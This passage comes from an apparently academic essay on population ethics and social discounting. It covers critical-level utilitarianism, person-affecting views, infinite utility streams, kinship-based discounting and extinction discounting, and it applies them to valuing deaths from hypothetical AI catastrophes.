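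The argument does not support a constant yearly discount rate. Lloyd observes that time matters in it only as a sign of how likely people are to owe their existence to the policy. Once enough generations have passed for that probability to be close to 1, the argument gives no reason to reduce the weight on later people any further, so harm in 1,000 years would count the same as harm in 10,000. The argument also cannot be used to appraise the risk of an AI-run dictatorship so cruel that life under it is worse than not existing, because Purves excludes such cases.

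### Different numbers of people

Even the strong form of anonymity applies only to comparisons between populations of equal size. Extinction would change how many people ever live, so an appraiser needs a population principle, a rule for ranking outcomes with different numbers of people.

Most of these rules set the utility of a neutral life at zero. A neutral life is exactly as good for the person as a life without any experiences, and a life above zero is worth living. The critical level is the lifetime utility at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts one fixed critical level, c, from each person's utility before adding:

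(u_1 − c) + … + (u_n − c)

If c is zero, this is total utilitarianism. The generalized version transforms both the utilities and the critical level by φ first.

Suppose that extinction prevents a billion lives, each with a lifetime utility of 10. At a critical level of 0, the loss is 10 billion units. At a critical level of 8, each life would have added only 2, so the loss is 2 billion. Raising the critical level from 0 to 8 therefore reduces the loss by the same factor as about 320 years of discounting at 0.5%. But the reduction is the same whether a life would have begun next year or in 10,000 years.

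People killed by the catastrophe need separate treatment because they exist in both outcomes. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, illustrate the difference with a critical level of 2 and two people with lifetime utilities of 4 and 1. The value of this outcome is 2 − 1 = 1. It would fall to 2 − 2 = 0 if the second person died early and their lifetime utility dropped to 0, but rise to 2 if they had never been born. A positive critical level can therefore count against creating someone without counting in favour of ending their life.

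In the next example, an AI catastrophe kills a billion people, lowering the lifetime utility of each from 10 to 6, and prevents a billion further lives with a utility of 10 each. The table gives the loss in billions of units of utility. The person-affecting view in the last row counts only effects on people who exist whatever happens.

| View | Lives cut short | Lives never begun | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
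| Total utilitarianism (c = 0) | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Critical level of 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Critical level of 12 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Person-affecting | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The third row shows that the result depends heavily on whether future lives would fall above or below the critical level. At c = 12, a life of utility 10 makes the outcome worse even though it is good for the person who lives it, so preventing it counts as a gain. If the catastrophe prevented more than two billion such lives, extinction would rank above survival on this view. A long future still affects the result when c is positive, but it may count against survival.

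None of these principles brings back discounting. Blackorby and colleagues already let population size vary in their 1995 paper, and the rules they arrived at use critical levels with no weights for dates. Strong Pareto rules out raising the critical level each year so that later lives add less, for the same reason that it rules out discounting by birth date.

### Choosing a critical level

The main reason for a positive critical level is to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Total utilitarianism implies that, for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Blackorby and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, Richard Sikora's Pareto plus principle, is enough to imply this. Pareto plus says that an outcome is better if one more person has a life above zero and everyone else is unaffected. If a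 billion people have utility 100, then by Pareto plus, adding 200 billion people at 0.5 is an improvement, and it brings the sum of utilities to 200 billion. Giving all 201 billion people a utility of 1 raises the sum to 201 billion, which is better again, so the huge population at utility 1 ranks above the original billion at 100. A critical level of 8 prevents this ranking, because each life at utility 1 then subtracts 7 from the total.

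The paper rejects Pareto plus on the grounds that people who never exist have no interests, so nobody gains by coming into existence or loses by not doing so. It still holds that an additional life above the critical level makes the outcome better. This fits awkwardly with Goodin's idea that a better outcome must be better for somebody, which the paper uses to support strong Pareto. If nobody gains by being created, adding a very happy person improves the outcome without being better for anybody. The paper avoids contradiction because it uses Goodin's idea only where the population is fixed. But this exception weakens the idea as a general truth about value, and a discounter might ask why birth dates should not be another exception.

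Blackorby and colleagues have a separate argument for keeping the critical level the same in every outcome. In their example, a small group leaves Earth by spaceship, settles on a distant planet and permanently loses contact. It seems that the settlers should be able to make an important decision that cannot affect anyone on Earth without finding out how many people still live there or how well. The axiom of existence independence guarantees this by requiring that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on whether unaffected people exist. If the critical level varied with the size or welfare of the population, the settlers would need to know about the people on Earth. Average utilitarianism violates existence independence because its critical level is the average utility of everyone who ever lives. It also implies that if the average is 10, preventing any number of further lives at 10 is no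 loss.

Positive critical levels also have an ugly consequence, which Gustaf Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion. With c at 8, one person with a wretched life of −10 contributes −18, while ten people with decent lives of 6 contribute −20, so the outcome with the wretched life ranks higher. Blackorby and colleagues also report a theorem that no principle satisfying their basic axioms avoids both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions if its rankings don't depend on the utility levels of unaffected people and it never recommends adding lives below zero. They keep the independence from unaffected people's utility levels and accept the sadistic conclusion. Others would rather accept the repugnant conclusion and set c at zero. Nobody has settled the choice from agreed premises, and the choice of c can change the size of the loss from extinction fivefold or reverse its sign.

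The choice of critical level, c, matters much less for harms that leave population size unchanged. If a dictatorship using AI surveillance reduces the lifetime utility of each of a billion people from 10 to 6, the loss is 4 billion at every critical level, because c cancels out.

### Views that count only effects on people

Person-affecting views reject this approach. On a strict version, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and no one can be worse off for never having existed. Extinction is then bad because of what it does to the people it kills, and the lives that never begin add nothing to its badness. This matches a common intuition, but the non-identity problem makes the view more radical than it first appears. The view also leaves out the 10 million victims in 2226 if none of them would have existed had the government acted. Even the long dictatorship would count as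 a loss only for people who would have lived either way, and not for anyone born later with a life worth living.

A middle position compares two outcomes only through the people who live in both. Larry Temkin showed in 1987 that the simplest version of this can rank outcomes in a cycle, with the first better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. A dash in the table means that the person never exists.

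| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 1 | – |
| V | 1 | – | 2 |
| W | – | 2 | 1 |

Only person 1 lives in both U and V, and is better off in U. Only person 3 lives in both V and W, and is better off in V. Only person 2 lives in both W and U, and is better off in W. So U is better than V, V is better than W, and W is better than U.

*The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto, 2024) shows that the problem remains even if one person's gain is not enough to decide a comparison and near-unanimity is required. Sakamoto's principle applies only if all but one of the possible people are strictly better off and the remaining person has no preference for the other outcome, for instance because they exist in only one of the two. In an example with two present and two future people, the first three people have utilities of 6, 4 and 2 in the first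 outcome, and the fourth does not exist. In the second outcome, the first three each have one unit less and the fourth exists at 7. Three people prefer the first outcome and the fourth cannot compare them, so the principle ranks the first higher. In the third outcome, the third person, who was at 1, does not exist, and the others each lose another unit. In the fourth, that person exists again at 7, and the others each lose one more unit. After eight comparisons, each apparently a step down, the sequence returns to the first outcome. The cycle is possible because no comparison includes a person's rise from 1 to 7, since the person does not exist in the outcome in between.

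Sakamoto also rules out the view that adding or removing a person leaves the outcome exactly as good as before. If everyone has a utility of 10, then on this view it makes no difference to remove one person and then restore that person at 11. Repeating these steps for everyone else in turn raises every person's utility from 10 to 11, yet the view implies that the outcome is no better than at the beginning.

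Sakamoto examines several ways out and finds problems with each. Fixing a value for non-existence, as critical-level views do, removes the cycles, but he objects that a billion people slightly below the critical level would then rank below a single person exactly at it. If many outcomes are instead declared incomparable, a difference in one person's existence can block a comparison in which everyone else gains. He concludes that Pareto may have to be limited to outcomes with the same population, where it contributes little to decisions about future generations. This does not affect the theorem against discounting, because its strong Pareto axiom already had that limit. A fixed critical level is also less of a problem for anyone who accepts that theorem, because the theorem already depends on comparing one person's utility with another's, which Sakamoto's setting does not allow.

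Incomparability faces a different problem when outcomes are uncertain. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) presents the problem using a choice between two careers, but the argument also applies to whether people exist. Suppose that outcomes with different numbers of people are never comparable, and that a fair coin decides which outcome occurs.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
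| 1 | Only Ann exists, with utility 10 | Only Bob exists, with utility 10 |
| 2 | Ann and Bob both exist, with utility 11 | Neither exists |

Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of existing under either prospect, but each would have a better life under prospect 2. A weak form of ex ante Pareto therefore ranks prospect 2 higher. However, prospect 1 always produces one person, and prospect 2 produces two people or none, so no possible outcome of prospect 2 is comparable with any possible outcome of prospect 1. Under a principle called negative dominance, a prospect can be better only if at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as some possible outcome of the other, so prospect 2 is not better.

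Tarsney and colleagues take this as an argument against incomparability in general, but they accept that its defenders can avoid the conclusion by giving up negative dominance, which they think is the most natural reply. They deliberately use a modest version of Pareto, which applies only when every possible person has the same chance of existing under both prospects, so that people who disagree about the value of existence can all accept it. A measure that lowers the probability of extinction raises the chance that later people will exist, so the principle does not rank it.

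## Reasons offered for keeping a pure time preference

Some economists defend a positive ρ by arguing that equal treatment of all generations is mathematically impossible if the future never ends, or that it would demand too much of people alive now. Others appeal to the special concern people have for their own descendants, or to the preferences citizens reveal when they save and vote. Economists who keep a positive ρ rarely claim that a life in 2226 is worth less than a life today.

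### Infinite futures

The theorem against discounting assumes that a finite number of people ever live. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans studied infinite streams of utility, with one number for each period, and Peter Diamond extended the work in 1965. In their setting, strong Pareto supports impatience, which here means giving more weight to earlier gains.

The argument assumes that the ranking of streams is complete, satisfies strong Pareto, and is continuous. Completeness means that any two streams can be ranked against each other. Strong Pareto now applies to periods, so raising utility in one period without lowering it in any other is an improvement. Continuity means that if every stream in a sequence is at least as good as a given stream D, and the sequence converges period by period to a limit, then the limit is also at least as good as D.

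Let D have a utility of 0.001 in the first period and 0 in every later one. Let Z have a utility of 0 in every period, and let E_t have 1 in period t and 0 in all others.

1. Strong Pareto ranks D above Z.
2. As t increases, the streams E_t settle on Z, because each period has a utility of 0 once t has moved past it.
3. If E_t were at least as good as D for an endless series of values of t, continuity would make Z at least as good as D. This contradicts step 1.
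4. So from some period onwards, E_t is not at least as good as D. Since the ranking is complete, D must be better.

A thousandth of a unit now is therefore better than a whole unit in the distant future, and the same argument works for a millionth. A ranking that treated all periods equally would value the whole unit the same in any period, so it would always rank E_t above D and break one of the three assumptions. Diamond's result also holds when continuity uses a stricter test of closeness, under which two streams are close only if the largest gap between them in any period is small, but the proof is longer.

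An endless future is the premise that was missing from the case for geometric discounting. With a finite population, stationarity allowed β to be 1 or more. If the future is endless, continuity forces β below 1, given stationarity and the assumption that periods can be assessed separately. Kenneth Arrow found the argument crushing, although Koopmans had begun with a single consumer planning over an endless future rather than a series of generations.

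One reply is that the future will end. If the number of periods is finite, however large, the undiscounted sum is complete and continuous and satisfies strong Pareto. An appraiser does not need to know the final date, because each generation can be weighted by its chance of existing, and the sum stays finite if the expected number of people is finite.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) points out that this condition may fail. A constant yearly hazard h gives an expected duration of about 1/h years. If h is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and 1%, the average of 1/h is infinite, even though every hazard above zero gives a finite expected duration. The infinity comes entirely from hazards extremely close to zero. Ruling out hazards below one in a billion a year gives an expected duration of only about 1,600 years, but few people could explain why they chose that cutoff.

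Another reply is to give up continuity or completeness. Ord adds up endless streams with hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely large and infinitely small ones. A stream of 1 in every period has the infinite value ω, a stream of 2 in every period has 2ω, and a stream of 0 in the first period and 1 in every later period has ω − 1. The method satisfies strong Pareto, and rearranging finitely many periods doesn't change a stream's value. It avoids Koopmans's conclusion because every E_t has a value of 1, no matter how late the gain comes, while their limit Z has a value of 0. This breaks continuity, but it's hard to see what is wrong with that, since each E_t contains a unit of utility that Z lacks.

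A drawback of the method is that some comparisons depend on technical choices in constructing the hyperreals. For example, the stream 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on has a running total of 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, which keeps changing sign, and whether the stream is better than Z depends on those choices. An appraiser can leave such pairs unranked, which gives the same ordering as the older overtaking criterion: one stream is better than another if its running total moves ahead at some point and stays ahead. Or the appraiser can complete the ranking with the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees a complete ranking exists but doesn't provide a way to write it down. Ord cites proofs by Zame, Lauwers and Dubey that every ranking with strong Pareto and this kind of impartiality has one of these two defects.

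Delay is also a problem, because inserting a period of 0 before the stream 1, 2, 3, … gives 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which has a value lower by ω. Strong Pareto requires a lower value, even though it looks like impatience, because subtracting 1 from every period of the first stream produces the same numbers. The numbers represent what happens in each period but not to whom. The model of Blackorby and colleagues also represents whom it happens to, so it can distinguish a delay that leaves everyone's life as good as before from a loss to everyone.

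The gaps in an incomplete ranking matter little for AI catastrophes. If survival means positive utility in every period and extinction means zero, the running total of utility becomes higher under survival and stays higher. Preventing the 10 million deaths in 200 years changes only a finite part of the utility stream, so it is also easy to compare with letting them happen.

Even if all three assumptions hold, they justify very little discounting. They require only that the weights fade eventually, and a ρ of 0.0001% a year meets that requirement. At that rate, 10 million deaths in 200 years count as 9,998,000 today. An appraiser would need a different argument to justify a rate of 0.5% or 1.5%.

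### Excessive sacrifice

Arrow considered a case in which each unit the first generation invests yields a small return in every later period forever. The generation's loss is finite and the total gain has no limit, so without time preference, investing more is always better until that generation has almost nothing left.

The demand is less extreme if every generation saves, but it is still heavy. Arrow inferred that an economy with no pure time preference should save at least two-thirds of its income, which he called "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation", as Mogensen (2022) reports in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*

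A simple model shows where a figure of this size comes from. Suppose that capital earns a constant return, population is constant and all growth comes from saving. An economy that saves a share s of its income then grows at s times the return. On the best path the return equals the social discount rate r, since otherwise saving slightly more or less would raise total welfare. Growth is therefore g = s × r. With ρ = 0, the Ramsey rule says that r = ηg, so

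s = g/r = 1/η

If η is 1.5, the best saving rate is two-thirds. With a positive ρ, it falls to (r − ρ)/(ηr). The table gives the saving rate for a return of 4%, with no pure time preference and with a ρ of 1.5%, the rate that Nordhaus used. For each η, the last column gives the share of a small transfer today that could be wasted before the transfer stopped being worthwhile, if the recipient consumes a fifth as much as the giver.

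| η | Saving rate, ρ = 0 | Saving rate, ρ = 1.5% | Waste allowed in a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 42% | 91% |
| 2 | 50% | 31% | 96% |
| 3 | 33% | 21% | 99% |

Raising η from 1.5 to 3 lowers the saving rate more than adding a ρ of 1.5% does. A planner can therefore avoid Arrow's conclusion without discounting welfare, but only by accepting a strong case for redistribution among people alive now. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, recall that Stern's side used this point against Nordhaus, asking whether he really favoured transfers even if 99% of the money were lost. Technical progress also reduces the required saving, because it makes later people richer even if nobody saves for them.

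Arrow's worry applies to catastrophes as well as to capital. Maximising an undiscounted sum of lifetime utilities would justify a measure that killed 9 million people now to prevent 10 million similar deaths in 2226. That is a serious objection to simply maximising the sum. But doing so would also justify killing nine people to save ten others on the same afternoon, and no one would try to solve that problem by giving the ten less weight. The problem in both cases is how much some people have to give up for others, regardless of when the others live. Parfit made this reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that if we believe no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, we should say so directly.

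Blackorby and colleagues give an example in which three people live one after another, β is 1/2, and discounting does not protect the present generation at all.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Third person | Undiscounted sum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 28 | 4 | 44 | 76 | 41 |
| Y | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 | 42 |

The undiscounted sum is higher for X, where the first person has 28 units, but the discounted sum is higher for Y, where the first person has 24. Discounting therefore leaves the first person 4 units worse off, although its purpose was to spare that person a sacrifice. This happens because a discount rate also changes the weights of later people relative to each other. Moving from X to Y gives the second person 20 units, which count as 10, and takes 20 from the third, which count as 5. The net gain of 5 outweighs the first person's loss of 4.

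They recommend keeping the undiscounted objective and adding a constraint that prevents unacceptable suffering in the present generation. Suppose a third outcome becomes available, with utilities of 5, 40 and 50. Its undiscounted sum of 95 is the highest, but a minimum of 20 for the first person's utility excludes it. The best remaining outcome is X, which gives the first person 28. With discounting at β = 1/2, Y would still rank highest. In this case the minimum protects the present generation better than the discount rate does.

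A floor for the first person alone would leave the second person with 4, and they can make the same complaint when their turn comes. Applying the floor to everyone leaves only Y, which treats all generations alike. The function φ offers a gentler solution. If φ is the logarithm, Y scores 9.5, the new outcome 9.2 and X 8.5, because the rule gives extra weight to whoever is badly off, at any date.

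The proposal does not specify where the floor should be. If the floor is rigid and the present generation is exactly at it, the constraint forbids that generation to give up even one unit to prevent human extinction. Anyone who finds this absurd will want to allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough, and must then say how high. But discounters also have to decide how much sacrifice is too much when they choose ρ, and a floor makes that decision explicit.

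### Partiality towards descendants

Stern otherwise rejects pure time preference, but he thought one ethical argument for it had some force, namely that people may care more about their close relatives. Mogensen develops this into a view he calls discounting for kinship. Common-sense morality allows us to favour the next generation strongly, because they are our children, nephews and nieces. It also allows us to favour our grandchildren, though less, and the bond weakens with each generation. Kinship here means any family relationship that justifies special concern, biological or not.

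Mogensen answers Caney's charge of arbitrariness much as Lloyd does, by pointing to the partiality that people already accept towards their families. This partiality rests on agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting, unlike agent-neutral reasons such as the badness of pain, which apply to everybody.

Parfit discussed the idea of discounting by kinship in less than a page and made two objections. One was that kinship could not justify a constant discount rate. He argued that we owe some concern even to complete strangers, and that we should not care less about our descendants than about strangers. Kinship adds to this basic concern, and only the added concern can fade as our descendants become more distant.

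For example, suppose a stranger has a weight of 1 and a child has a weight of 50, and the extra 49 halves with each generation. A grandchild then has a weight of 25.5, and a descendant ten generations away has a weight of about 1.1. With 25 years between generations, the discount rate is about 2.7% a year between children and grandchildren, but only about 0.2% between the tenth generation and the eleventh. The weight never falls below a stranger's, which is a fiftieth of a child's.

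Mogensen accepts that the rate must decline. A declining rate can lead people to reverse their plans, as in Cowen's waste-disposal example, and Broome regards such incoherence as irrational. Mogensen replies that a society consists of different people at different times. Two people can disagree without either being inconsistent, and later generations may likewise have different loyalties from earlier ones. This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but in practice a long programme of AI regulation may still collapse if each generation revises it in favour of its own children.

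The comparison with strangers also limits how far the weight may fall. A constant ρ of 1.5% gives a life 500 years from now 1/1,710 of the weight of a life today. According to Mogensen, anyone who accepts that ratio for descendants must also value one member of the present group above 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500, leaving aside the risk of extinction. Ten million deaths 500 years from now would then count as at least 20,000 deaths today, compared with about a third of one death at a constant 3.5%.

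Mogensen's figure of 1/500 is a judgement, and one of his own examples supports a lower one. He says that parents may buy their child an expensive present when the money could help children in extreme poverty, which implies weighting their own child's welfare hundreds or thousands of times more heavily. If that is permissible, 1,710 is not obviously too high. Perhaps the common-sense view of presents is wrong, as Peter Singer has argued, but then the common-sense support for kinship discounting is weaker too. Mogensen adds that most of this partiality is permitted but not required, so a generation that counted its descendants equally with itself would do nothing wrong.

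#### Harms imposed and benefits withheld

Parfit also objected that kinship gives no reason to discount grave harms that we inflict, because here "special relations make no moral difference". Mogensen finds this hard to believe. In the trolley case, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. Many people think this is permissible, but the reasons against it are much stronger if the one person is the bystander's own child. So relationships do affect the ethics of harming.

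Kinship discounting requires that strangers have a weaker claim against being harmed, but this reply shows only that people have an additional reason not to harm their own children. A factory owner may pay for her daughter's education instead of a stranger's, and partiality makes a large difference to that choice. It makes very little difference to whether she may save the money for it by dumping poison in a stranger's water, which would still be wrong.

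The distinction between withholding a benefit and imposing a harm matters for AI because governments and companies can do either. A government that declines to pay for defences against AI systems built elsewhere withholds a benefit from later people, and their more distant kinship may reduce how much it owes them. A company that releases a dangerous system, or a government that licenses it, helps to impose the harm. The later victims can object in the same way as the people with the poisoned water, and being distantly related to those responsible does not weaken their objection.

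Mogensen also points to the non-identity problem, which on some accounts of harm means that the decision did not harm its distant victims. He concludes only that a special rule about inflicting harm is difficult to apply, not that their suffering is unimportant. The difficulty is real for harms centuries away, but it does not support discounting an attack in the next few years, because most of the victims are already alive.

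#### Whose descendants?

It is also hard to base a time preference on kinship because most people have no known relationship to most of those who will live in 2226. Mogensen considers citizens of rich countries who must choose between helping poor countries now and reducing climate damage there later. Both groups are strangers to them, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer the earlier group. Kinship also gives each person a different set of weights, but an appraisal needs a single set.

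Mogensen answers with an example about collective reasons. Hiroko's son Kasei and Nadezhda's daughter Nikki are drowning, and so is Zoya, a stranger to all of them. The parents can save exactly two people if they work together, and none if they act alone. Neither parent has reason to prefer the other's child to Zoya, but together they have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki. In the same way, Mogensen argues, everyone now alive may together have reasons to favour the next generation, since it consists of their children. From this collective standpoint nobody is a stranger, and a single set of declining weights makes sense. He mentions risks from AI as one of the problems that might call for taking this standpoint.

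The idea suits a treaty between most of the world's governments better than a national appraisal. When one country's finance ministry assesses a measure that protects people everywhere, most of the people protected are descendants of people in other countries. Mogensen also leaves open whether humanity as a whole can have reasons of its own, and what those reasons would require of individuals. The collective standpoint does not permit a steeper discount either. If explorers found human beings on another planet, those people would be strangers to the world community, and it is a matter of luck that there are none. The limit on how little a distant descendant may count therefore still applies.

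Kinship discounting does not solve Arrow's problem either. The weight it gives to future people stops falling, so a large enough population in the far future can still outweigh everyone alive today. Mogensen accepts this and says that very great sacrifices may be required after all.

### Two kinds of ranking

Lloyd's distinction between which outcome is better and what people are required to do also applies to economists' formulas. A formula can rank outcomes by how good they are impartially, or by how strong a particular society's reasons are for bringing them about. Kinship discounting ranks them in the second way, so it is compatible with the theorem. Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, argues that the standard philosophical account of pure time preference attributes to economists a commitment they need not accept. Mogensen's explanation is that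 economists kept the mathematical form of Ramsey's theory but not necessarily his utilitarianism. Showing that later welfare is just as valuable as earlier welfare is therefore not enough to refute an economist whose formula ranks outcomes by a society's reasons.

Kelleher thinks pure time preference might be defensible in certain circumstances, but he also sets out a further argument that, if sound, would defeat its usual form.

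The second meaning removes one obstacle to discounting, but it doesn't justify attaching weights to dates. If a couple's child would have a better life by being born a year later, discounting by birth date can still favour the earlier birth, whereas weighting by kinship can't, because the child is equally theirs in both cases. A ranking based on kinship can therefore satisfy strong Pareto, but it violates anonymity. It weights people by their relationship to those choosing, and birth date is only a rough guide to that relationship.

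The distinction should also affect how an appraiser reports a result. If a kinship weight reduces 10 million deaths to the equivalent of 20,000, the smaller number measures how much the present generation must do to prevent the deaths, and presenting it as the size of the catastrophe would be misleading.

### Influence that runs only forwards

Lloyd proposes a different relationship that fades with time. Two people share what he calls a region of moral concern to the extent that the laws of nature allow them to influence the same events. Beard and Kaczmarek describe his example of Betty, who is trapped in a bunker with the controls for two missiles. One will hit a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years. She can stop only one of them. On Lloyd's view, she has a stronger special duty to the first town because its residents share more of the future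 with her. To favour that town, she would have to discount the later deaths by at least about 0.26% a year.

Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that sharing a region is enough to create a duty. People alive today could have wronged the same victims, and would then have shared a duty to compensate them. They say it would be absurd if this mere possibility gave living people a stronger claim on one another.

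Beard and Kaczmarek prefer an argument about who is able to help. People in the present can affect people in the future, who cannot affect them in return. They compare this to a mine where injured miners lie in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that allows movement only from A to B. Only people in A can help the injured there, while people from both shafts can help the injured in B. If all the rescuers cared equally about everyone, the injured in B would receive more care. They conclude that rescuers in A should give priority to A, and that present people should likewise give priority to the present.

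The strength of this argument depends on whether later people will be able to help. If the 10 million deaths in 2226 can be prevented at any time up to 2225, eight generations will have the chance to prevent them, and the present one can reasonably leave some of the work to its successors. An appraiser could allow for this by estimating the probability that somebody else will act, which is separate from the value of the lives. If an AI system is going to cause extinction in ten years, nobody later can help, and the argument gives no reason to discount the loss. The same is true of a dictatorship that only people now alive can prevent. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves conclude that a preference for present welfare probably does not weaken the case for reducing risks to human existence.

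They also discuss the view that only people who exist now matter, which is the strictest form of the person-affecting position. They suggest that on this view, pure time preference should follow the human death rate, which was about 0.8% in 2021. But a constant rate of 0.8% makes the view look more moderate than it is. After 200 years, it would still leave a fifth of the original weight, equivalent to about 2 million of the 10 million deaths, although everyone now alive will almost certainly be dead by then. Someone who holds the view should give these deaths no weight at all.

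### Market behaviour and democratic choice

Some economists think that ρ should be based on people's actual choices rather than on moral philosophy. People show how they compare the present with the future when they save and borrow, and the interest rate reflects these choices. They argue that a government that used a lower rate would replace its citizens' preferences with those of its advisers. Beard and Kaczmarek call this the positivist approach and trace it to Ramsey, who kept a term for pure time preference in his formulas partly because a theory of saving has to take account of the preferences people actually have.

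Market rates matter to an appraisal because money spent on one project could earn a return elsewhere, but that argument concerns resources, not the value of later welfare. Market rates are weak evidence about ρ, because an interest rate at best measures r, and under the Ramsey rule many values of ρ are compatible with the same r. Suppose that the market return is 5% and consumption grows by 2% a year. If η is 1, ρ must be 3%, and the 10 million deaths in 200 years would count as about 27,000 deaths today. If η is 2, ρ is 1%, and they would count as 1.4 million. If η is 2.5, ρ is zero, and they would count as the full 10 million.

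Saving decisions also mostly concern the saver's own life and family. Someone who borrows to take a holiday this year is impatient for their own pleasure, and that impatience can't justify discounting the welfare of people not yet born, for the reason Cowen gives in his argument about waiting. Those people don't trade in today's markets, so interest rates don't reflect their preferences. Taxes, risk and restrictions on borrowing also affect the rates.

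Marglin argued that a government should answer to its current citizens. If most of them care less about the distant future and vote accordingly, officials who set ρ at zero are imposing their own morality on the electorate. This democratic argument doesn't depend on the market, and it is a real objection to economists who would choose a discount rate without asking anyone.

Cowen and Parfit answered the appeal to democracy in their 1992 chapter *Against the Social Discount Rate* by separating two questions: whether a community is justified in caring less about the later effects of its policies, and whether its government should overrule the majority if most people believe it is justified. The appeal to democracy bears only on the second question. Knowing that the government will respect the result of the vote doesn't help a voter decide whether deaths in 2226 matter less than deaths today.

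Under this reply, elected governments may still use a positive ρ, and officials still have a duty to apply it. But the majority's preference doesn't make the harm any smaller. An official told to use 0.5% a year can do so and still tell ministers that the calculation counts 10 million deaths as 3.7 million.

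## How probability enters when outcomes are uncertain

An official who rejects impatience, kinship and voters' preferences as grounds for discounting still has a reason to give later welfare less weight, because the people concerned may never exist. Anyone who counts all lives equally has to allow for this possibility, and the resulting discount can look exactly like pure time preference. The theorem against discounting by date doesn't address this possibility, because it assumes that outcomes are certain.

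### Deriving extinction discounting

Suppose three generations could live one after another. The first certainly exists, but before each later one there is a 10% chance that the world ends. If they exist, their utilities are u_1, u_2 and u_3. This gives a prospect with three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| World ends after generation 1 | 0.10 | u_1 |
| World ends after generation 2 | 0.09 | u_1 + u_2 |
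| All three generations live | 0.81 | u_1 + u_2 + u_3 |

Now assume that outcomes are better the higher their total utility, and prospects are better the higher their expected total. The appraiser multiplies each total by its probability and adds the results. The first generation appears in every row, so its utility gets a weight of 1. The second appears only in the last two rows, which have a combined probability of 0.90, and the third only in the last. The expected total is

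u_1 + 0.90 × u_2 + 0.81 × u_3

In general, the weight on welfare at date t is the probability that the people living then will exist. With a constant hazard rate h, this probability is (1 − h)^t, which is the same as geometric discounting with β = 1 − h. The date affects the weight only through this probability. If generation 3 were certain to exist whenever generation 2 did, its weight would also be 0.90, even if it lived a thousand years later.

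If humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction from causes unrelated to AI until 2226, the 10 million deaths count as 8 million, before accounting for the probability that the AI system would cause them.

Introducing a critical level c changes each term to its probability times (u_t − c), which doesn't change the weight on an extra unit of utility. In *Discounting, Risk and Inequality*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) make this point about discount rates in general and add that the critical level may still affect which policy is best.

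Measures against extinction need different treatment because they change the weights. Suppose a measure cuts the first hazard in the example from 10% to 5%. The weights on generations 2 and 3 rise from 0.90 and 0.81 to 0.95 and 0.855. If every generation has a utility of 1, the expected total rises from 2.71 to 2.805. An appraiser who kept the original weights would find no benefit, because the measure doesn't make any generation better off if it exists. Fleurbaey and Zuber therefore say that when there is a risk of early extinction, a policy's effects on later consumption may not be its most important effects, and that economists need other tools for valuing changes in the probability of catastrophe.

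### Impartiality when the world may end

The derivation assumed that an appraiser should maximise expected total utility. *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) derives this objective from a requirement of impartiality. The paper starts from an idea that William Vickrey and John Harsanyi developed independently, in which a decision-maker chooses as if she had an equal chance of being each member of society. With a fixed number of people, maximising her own expected utility means maximising average utility, which ranks options in the same order as total utility.

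Giving everyone the same chance of selection doesn't work if generations could continue without end, because the chances would add up to more than 1 if they were positive and to 0 if they were zero. Chichilnisky and colleagues therefore equalise each person's chance of selection given that their generation comes into existence. In the example with three generations of one person each, the expected number of people is 2.71. The chances of selection are 1/2.71, or 36.9%, for the first person, 33.2% for the second and 29.9% for the third. Dividing each chance by the probability that the person exists gives 36.9%. The decision-maker's expected utility is then the extinction-discounted total divided by 2.71.

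The method works only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and population growth can make it infinite. If each generation is 2% larger than the last and the hazard is 1% per generation, the expected size of each generation is about 1% larger than that of the one before, so the expected total is infinite.

Each person's utility must also have an upper and a lower bound. Suppose the chance of surviving halves with each generation, while the utility of each survivor doubles. The expected number of people is then finite, but total expected utility is infinite because every generation adds the same amount. With an upper bound, the total can't exceed that bound multiplied by the expected number of people.

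Chichilnisky and colleagues consider natural hazards, such as the gradual brightening of the sun, asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, and treat them as beyond human influence. Risk from AI doesn't fit this treatment because it depends on what companies and governments do. They do allow policy to change the size of each generation, by giving people who never exist a utility of zero and setting a fixed limit on how many people each generation could contain. This leads to expected total utility rather than the average, but it also sets the critical level at zero. The argument from impartiality therefore supports the weights on people who may exist, but it assumes the value of their existing at all.

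### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi also published a theorem in 1955 that doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) presents a version for prospects. It assumes that each person's utility before the uncertainty is resolved is the expected value of their utility across the possible outcomes, that society ranks prospects by the expected value of a number assigned to each outcome, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. If the ranking depends only on people's expected utilities, satisfies anonymity, and always places one prospect above another when it gives everyone a higher expected utility, society must rank prospects by the sum of expected utilities.

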